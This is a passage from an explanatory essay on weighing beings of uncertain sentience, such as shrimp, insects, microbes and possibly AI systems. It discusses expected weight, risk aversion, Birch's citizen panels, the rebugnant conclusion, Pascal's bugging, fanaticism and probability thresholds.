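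Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's doubts about taking Sebo's chapter titles literally also apply to full weight in general. One doubt is that a one in a trillion chance of harm is too small to justify assuming that the harm will happen. A threshold solves that problem, but not the problem that some possible harms rule each other out, which they also raise. For example, a trap might kill a crab today or leave it in pain tomorrow, but it can't do both. If both outcomes are likely enough to pass the threshold, we can't consistently assume that each will happen. Multiplying each harm by its probability avoids the contradiction, because it doesn't require us to assume that either will happen.

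### How much risk to accept

There is a more principled reason to depart from simple multiplication, which is that some people are averse to risk. Hayley Clatterbuck, in *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, a report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, shows that different kinds of risk aversion have opposite effects. (She and Bob Fischer also published a paper on the subject, "Navigating Uncertainty about Sentience", in *Ethics*, in 2025.)

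Suppose, with invented numbers, that we can relieve either 1 unit of human suffering or the suffering of a large group of shrimp. The shrimp have a 10% chance of being sentient, and if they are, their suffering amounts to 20 units. The table shows how much suffering would remain.

| Choice | Shrimp sentient (10%) | Shrimp not sentient (90%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the humans | −20 | 0 | −2 |
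| Help the shrimp | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Helping the shrimp has the higher expected value. For someone who especially wants to avoid the worst outcomes, an approach developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak starts with the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement multiplied by something smaller than its probability, such as the probability squared. Helping the humans then scores −20 + 0.9² × 20, or −3.8, while helping the shrimp still scores −1, so this person favours the shrimp even more strongly.

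Someone else may mainly want to avoid wasting their efforts, so they look at how much suffering their choice removes. Helping the humans certainly removes 1 unit. Helping the shrimp removes either nothing or 20 units, and the same formula gives 0 + 0.1² × 20, or 0.2. Since 0.2 is less than 1, this person helps the humans.

In effect, the first person treats the 10% chance as 19%, and the second treats it as 1%. Full weight takes the first person's attitude to an extreme, counting only the worst possibility and so treating 10% as 100%. Risk aversion alone therefore doesn't support full weight, and it can support a steeper discount than multiplying by the probability does.

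Clatterbuck finds the same pattern with more realistic estimates. When she compares helping humans with helping shrimp, expected value and aversion to the worst outcomes both heavily favour the shrimp, while aversion to wasted effort favours the humans. Helping chickens, which are numerous and probably sentient, ranks above both on all three approaches.

Clatterbuck also considers people who dislike acting on very uncertain probabilities. They may prefer to help animals that are more clearly sentient, or to fund research on the others. She does not recommend any of these attitudes.

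People who worry about wasted effort could also spread their money across several species. If shrimp, honeybees, black soldier flies, mealworms and silkworms each had an independent 10% chance of being sentient, there would be a 41% chance that at least one was. But Clatterbuck doubts that the chances are independent. If honeybees are sentient, for example, black soldier flies may be more likely to be sentient too.

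### Birch's alternative to a calculation

Birch asks whether a being is a "sentience candidate" rather than letting a calculation settle these questions. A being qualifies if there is enough evidence to make its sentience a realistic possibility, and enough to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. Being unable to rule out sentience isn't enough. His candidates include octopuses, all adult insects, and human fetuses from the start of the second trimester. He calls spiders and nematode worms "investigation priorities" because we urgently need more evidence about them.

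On Birch's view, it is reckless or negligent to create risks of suffering for a sentience candidate without considering which precautions would be proportionate. Experts would decide which beings are candidates, but panels of ordinary citizens, ideally at least 150 people, would decide what is proportionate. They would ask four questions about each proposal:

- Is it permissible in principle, given our laws and shared values?
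- Does it reduce the risk to an acceptable level, or at least as far as any permissible option can?
- Does it avoid imposing more harm or cost than is reasonably necessary?
- Is it consistent with how we treat other risks?

Birch calls this "a procedure, not a decision rule". He thinks a calculation can't settle these cases because there are no agreed probabilities and often no common unit for the harms and benefits. For example, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on research that knowingly risks creating sentient AI. A moratorium might prevent a new kind of being from suffering, but it might also forgo economic gains that would make many human lives easier. Experts who convert both into one unit have to decide how much each matters, and Birch thinks a democracy should not leave that decision to them.

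Probabilities still have a place in Birch's procedure. Experts would tell the panel how likely a risk was and how confident they were, and they could present a cost-benefit analysis as long as the panel wasn't bound by it. A panel member could even use expected weight to decide how to vote. Birch agrees with the cook who multiplies about lobsters, and considers it proportionate to ban boiling them alive without stunning them first.

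Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that what Birch's principles require in practice depends on what "proportionate" means, which he leaves largely to the panels. They expect human panels to protect human interests. If so, a panel might discount insects far more steeply than anyone's estimates of *p* and *w* would justify. The expected weight principle at least requires people to state their discount, so that others can challenge it.

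Sebo says that Birch's book and his own are mostly complementary, since Birch concentrates on policy in the near future and Sebo on ethical theory and the long run. Birch gives no figure comparable to Sebo's one in a thousand, but Sebo thinks Birch has a higher one in mind. Some of their differences may be only about wording. When Birch calls something an investigation priority and Sebo says it merits consideration, both may mean that we should study it.

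Sebo sees two disagreements that may be more substantial. First, Birch's book focuses on the chance that a being is sentient, while Sebo also considers other grounds for moral standing. Second, Birch looks for reforms that all reasonable views can accept as fair. Sebo cites John Adenitire's objection that this could give a veto to anyone with a reasonable view that favours the status quo.

We may not need the same rule for every decision. In *The Role of Neuroscience in Precise, Precautionary, and Probabilistic Accounts of Sentience*, Adam Shriver recommends precaution for basic protections and probabilities for weighing costs against benefits. When protection costs little, as with pain relief for unresponsive patients, full weight and expected weight will usually lead to the same decision, and a law that requires the protection is easier to follow than one that requires a calculation. But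 a charity with a fixed budget can't help one animal without having less to spend on another, so it needs to know whether an animal's chance of mattering is 10% or 90%.

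## Tiny probabilities and huge populations

A single insect may have very little expected weight, but there are about 10¹⁹ insects, or ten billion billion. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong consider what follows if insects have a 10% chance of having one millionth of a human's sentience. If we use that millionth as *w*, the total expected weight of all insects, in human units, is:

0.1 × 0.000001 × 10¹⁹ = 10¹²

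By this calculation, insects together have the weight of a trillion humans, more than a hundred times the weight of the roughly eight billion humans who exist. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong illustrate this with a citizens' panel. If each species had seats in proportion to its total weight, insects would have about a hundred representatives for every one representing humans.

The result holds even when the inputs change a lot. At a 10% chance of sentience, humanity's total would be larger only if an insect's *w* were below about 1/125,000,000. The precautionary principle widens the gap by making the insects' total ten times larger, because it does not discount for doubt about their sentience.

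The sum also assumes that welfare adds up across individuals, which is not part of the expected weight principle. Someone who thinks that no number of mild headaches could be worse than an hour of torture could give each insect a small expected weight and still deny that any number of insects could outweigh a human. But few people reject addition altogether, since most of us would save ten strangers rather than one.

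### From Parfit's puzzle to ants

In *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (*Ethics, Policy & Environment*, 2023), Sebo asks what such sums imply for classical utilitarianism, the theory that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves and that we should maximize the total of pleasure minus pain.

Sebo begins with a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose we can bring about either a million people with a million units of pleasure each, or two million people with 999,999 units each. Many people prefer the larger population, because everyone in it is almost as happy and the total is nearly twice as large. But if we keep doubling the population and taking one unit from each person, we eventually reach a vast population whose members have only one unit each, with a far greater total than at the start. The same reasoning implies that this population would be better than the first, which Parfit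 called the "repugnant conclusion."

Sebo's version replaces the barely happy people with ants. If a population of ants would have more total pleasure than a population of humans, even though each ant would have much less than each human, utilitarianism implies that we should bring about the ant population, all else equal. Sebo calls this the rebugnant conclusion. We could avoid it by denying that human and ant welfare are comparable, that a greater total is always better, or that we must always do what is best. Sebo thinks it is better to accept the conclusion than to give up some or all of these claims.

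### Pascal's bugging

The rebugnant conclusion would still follow if we knew that ants were sentient, but Sebo's other problem depends on uncertainty. He calls it "Pascal's bugging", after Eliezer Yudkowsky's puzzle "Pascal's mugging". In Yudkowsky's puzzle, a stranger asks you for $10 and promises to return with $20 tomorrow. You don't believe him, so he promises more and more. If the promised sum grows faster than your confidence shrinks, the expected value of paying him eventually becomes positive.

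In Pascal's bugging, a huge population of microbes replaces the huge sum of money. The microbes certainly exist, but they are very unlikely to be sentient, and would have very little welfare if they were. They can still take priority if there are enough of them. The table compares the insects above with an invented population of microbes.

| | Insects | Microbes |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 10¹⁹ | 10³⁰ |
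| Chance of sentience | 10% | 1 in a billion |
| Weight if sentient | 1 millionth | 1 billionth |
| Total expected weight | 10¹² | 10¹² |
| Total with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 | 10¹² | 0 |

Both populations have the same total expected weight, but only the microbes' total depends on a very small probability. Sebo's own example is nematodes, tiny worms with about 300 neurons each. He cites an informal estimate that Earth has between 10²³ and 10²⁴ neurons, most of them in small land arthropods, fish and nematodes. He thinks nematodes may be numerous enough for their expected welfare to be significant in total, despite a very low chance of sentience.

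AI systems could raise the same problem. Sebo imagines a future in which humans build networks of artificial minds in space. These minds might be less likely to be sentient than animals and have less capacity for welfare, but there could be so many of them that their total expected weight would still be greater.

### Accepting the conclusions in theory

Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept both conclusions in theory. He gives little weight to our sense that they are absurd, because self-interest, prejudice against other species and difficulty grasping large numbers would make them seem absurd even if they were true. But he thinks utilitarians can avoid some of the consequences in practice.

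One reason is tractability, which is how much progress we can make on a problem. Insects have many offspring, most of which die young. We could easily create more insects, but we don't know how to make sure their lives contain more pleasure than pain.

Another reason is that what happens to humans indirectly affects everyone who comes later. If humanity survives, it may learn how to help small animals on a large scale, or spread happy minds beyond Earth. So even a utilitarian who thinks most future welfare will belong to nonhumans might do best to look after humans now.

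Sebo applies the expected weight principle to climate change. A warmer world may have more small animals, so if their lives are good on balance, warming could increase total welfare for a while. Warming could still be bad in the long run, because it increases the risk of human extinction. This supports the ordinary view that climate change is bad, though for an unusual reason.

Sebo admits that these reasons are limited. We could ignore microbes if we had no knowledge of their welfare and no power over it, but having very little of each may not justify ignoring them. Suppose microbes have a billion times humanity's total expected weight, and a given effort would improve their welfare proportionally a millionth as much as it could improve ours. Helping the microbes would still do a thousand times as much expected good as helping us.

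The reasons may also be temporary. Sebo thinks the best population in the far future will probably consist of either many more beings that are much smaller or far fewer that are much larger, rather than beings like us.

### Is fanaticism a mistake?

Pascal's bugging relies on fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good or harm can outweigh any certain moderate one. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, illustrates the view with a choice between two charities. Given $2,000, one charity will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other will research a speculative kind of computer that has a minute chance of one day supporting infinitely many happy lives. The research has greater expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

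Wilkinson shares the intuition that this can't be right, but he doesn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, participants were unwilling to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. He also gives arguments for fanaticism that don't assume we should maximize expected value.

One argument, which Sebo takes from Nicholas Beckstead, proceeds by small steps. A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives seems better than saving one life for certain. It also seems worth reducing that chance by another millionth of its size if success would then save vastly more lives. After about 14 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If each step is an improvement, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain.

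Beckstead and Thomas (2021) show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every theory has an unattractive implication in this kind of case. It implies that we should accept the final gamble, that we should at some step refuse a tiny increase in risk for an arbitrarily large gain, or that a chain of improvements doesn't always end in something better than the starting point. Wilkinson grants that refusing one of the steps might seem only a minor drawback.

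A stronger argument concerns places we can't affect. Petra Kosonen sets out a version in *Expected Value Fanaticism*. The numbers here are invented to illustrate it. Suppose we can either create one happy life for certain or take a 10% chance of creating 11. A distant planet has a 10% chance of containing no happy lives and a 9% chance of containing each number from 1 to 10. Our gamble succeeds only if the distant planet has none. The table shows the chance of each total across both planets.

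| Total happy lives | Take the certain life | Take the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

The gamble replaces a 1% chance of one happy life with a 1% chance of 11 happy lives and changes nothing else, so it is better overall. If the distant planet is irrelevant to our choice, the gamble must also be better when we consider only our own planet. The same reasoning works for any probability above zero if the prize is large enough.

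Kosonen doesn't think the arguments for fanaticism are conclusive. Some of the principles behind them conflict in cases with infinitely many possible outcomes, and she shows that fanatics can end up paying to keep something they could have kept for free. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, adds that fanaticism would require us to spend our lives pursuing tiny chances of infinite value.

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that we should ignore very small probabilities because we only live once. Maximizing expected value works well over a long series of gambles, because wins and losses average out, but nobody lives long enough for this to happen with gambles that have tiny chances of success. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, so such gambles could eventually succeed if everyone takes them.

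This reply is less convincing for microbes. If microbes aren't sentient, every attempt to help them fails, however many people try. Gambles on microbe sentience could average out only when combined with gambles on many other questions.

### Can a threshold solve the problem?

A threshold would let us ignore the microbes. As Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* points out, we could treat very low probabilities as zero and maximize expected value as usual among the remaining possibilities. This has some merit when our estimates are little better than guesses. Probably no one can tell a one-in-a-billion chance that the microbes are sentient from a one-in-a-trillion chance, yet moving from the first to the second cuts their total expected weight from over a hundred times humanity's to about an eighth of it.

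However, it is hard to say where the threshold should be. Sebo and Long report that the thresholds in Monton's survey of the literature generally range from one in ten thousand to one in ten quadrillion, a trillionfold difference. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen explains that the naturalist Buffon chose one in ten thousand because it was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet used similar reasoning to arrive at 1 in 144,768. Monton suggests one in two quadrillion, but thinks people can reasonably choose different thresholds. The microbes in the table would count under Monton's threshold but not under Buffon's.

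Expected weight keeps the jump in weight at a threshold small for a single being, but the jump can still be large for a population. Suppose our estimate of the chance that insects are sentient rises from just below one in a thousand to exactly one in a thousand, with *w* still at one millionth. The insects' total then jumps from zero to 10¹⁰ under expected weight, slightly more than humanity's, and to 10¹³ under full weight, more than a thousand times humanity's.

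Insects with a 10% chance of sentience would still count, because 10% is above every threshold that Monton lists. A threshold can therefore prevent Pascal's bugging but not the rebugnant conclusion.

The result also depends on which probability we compare with the threshold. In Sebo and Long's example, a one in forty chance of moral standing and a one in forty chance of harm give a one in 1,600 risk of harming a moral patient, which we may ignore if the threshold is one in a thousand. But if the action affects a thousand such beings and all the risks are independent, the chance of harming at least one moral patient is about 46%, which is far too high to ignore.

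But the risks are not independent if the beings belong to one species and either all have moral standing or all lack it. The chance of harming a moral patient is then at most one in forty, however many beings there are. If the action would also harm either all of them or none of them, the chance remains one in 1,600. The expected number of moral patients harmed is about 0.6 in each case, so someone who uses expected weights without a threshold gives the action the same weight each time, while someone with a threshold has to know how the risks are related.

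Large numbers therefore don't necessarily get the microbes over a threshold. Some of the 10³⁰ microbes would almost certainly be sentient if each had its own independent chance, but if their sentience depends on a single fact about what microbes are like, the chance that any of them is sentient stays at one in a billion.

We can also get a probability below a threshold by describing outcomes more finely. Suppose a machine will certainly kill someone tomorrow, at a random second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the chance of death in any one second is below Buffon's threshold, but we obviously shouldn't ignore the death. Lundgren and Stefánsson make this kind of objection in *Against the de minimis principle*, arguing that a threshold will either lead us to ignore risks that matter, such as a person's certain death, or be unusable for people with limited time and information.

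A threshold for ignoring tiny probabilities can also weaken Sebo's reason for helping humans first, because one person's chance of making a difference to humanity's survival may be tiny. Kosonen describes an asteroid that many defence systems could probably stop together, though each has only a tiny chance of stopping it. If everyone ignores tiny chances, nobody fires and the asteroid hits. We can avoid this by considering what everyone could achieve together, but then we have to decide whose actions to group.

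### Does the argument demote humans?

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that the ideas in *The Moral Circle* would radically demote humans, although Sebo's advice is mild. Sebo takes seriously the possibilities that insects and AI systems matter, that all moral patients have an equal stake in life, that welfare adds up across individuals, and that equal interests count equally regardless of species, material, place or time. Together, these ideas imply that a runaway trolley should hit a human stranger rather than two ants. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that taking each idea seriously doesn't require taking the combination seriously.

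Expected weights make the trolley case only a little less extreme. If ants have a 20% to 40% chance of mattering, and an equal stake in life if they do, it takes three to six ants to outweigh the stranger. With the much lower figures from the start of this section (a 10% chance of mattering and a weight of one millionth), a colony of ten million ants counts as much as one human.

Sebo concludes that humans "might not always take priority" and should prioritize themselves less than they do. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong compare this to advising a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less often. They argue that if fish and insects together matter far more than we do, our treatment of them is an atrocity that calls for much stronger language.

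They add that someone who is sure we shouldn't sacrifice humans for insects can instead conclude that at least one of Sebo's premises is false. One author is tempted to accept that humans don't deserve their usual priority, while the other is more inclined to change the principles.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, discusses the "yayflies" in a novel by Ned Beauman, insects bred to spend their few hours of adult life in bliss. He supposes that they have a 0.1% chance of being sentient and that each would experience a millionth of the pleasure in a human life. If we could produce a hundred million a day with the resources that sustain one human, then over a human lifetime of 100,000 days, these figures imply that their expected pleasure would be 10,000 times the human's, though Schwitzgebel gives the answer as a thousand. He invites anyone who rejects this result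 to consider whether classical utilitarianism is mistaken.

Rejecting utilitarianism may not be enough to keep humans first, since other theories also need a way to compare a little good for many beings with a lot of good for a few. Replacing the expected weight principle with full weight would make the yayflies count a thousand times more. Keeping humans first requires rejecting something more specific, such as the claim that small amounts of welfare can add up to outweigh a human life.

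Sebo argues that we should give humans some priority for now because we have special relationships with other humans, need to look after ourselves in order to help anyone else, and know much more about helping humans than about helping insects. Many policies would also benefit both, such as ending factory farming, which contributes to pandemics and climate change.

Relationships can explain why you should save your child over a colony of ants, but they don't explain why you should save a stranger from another country over the ants. They can also be a reason to put others first, because Sebo thinks we have special duties to those we have harmed, including animals. Self-care justifies meeting our needs, but probably not most of what people in rich countries spend on themselves. Any view can support policies that benefit everyone, but we still have to decide what to do when interests conflict.

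Our limited ability to help is a better answer. If we don't know whether insects' lives are good or bad on balance, we don't know whether to want more insects or fewer, and giving them most of our resources could do more harm than good. This limit explains much of the gap between Sebo's premises and his advice. It doesn't justify the priority we usually give humans, and Sebo doesn't say that it does. He accepts that we might one day have a duty to devote most of our resources to nonhumans, if we become able to do so sustainably.

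The objection that Sebo is too mild still has some force, because ignorance is a reason to learn more. He does recommend building the knowledge, power and political will to help other sentient beings. But if insects may have a hundred times humanity's total moral weight, his premises seem to support spending far more on that work now than his cautious wording suggests.
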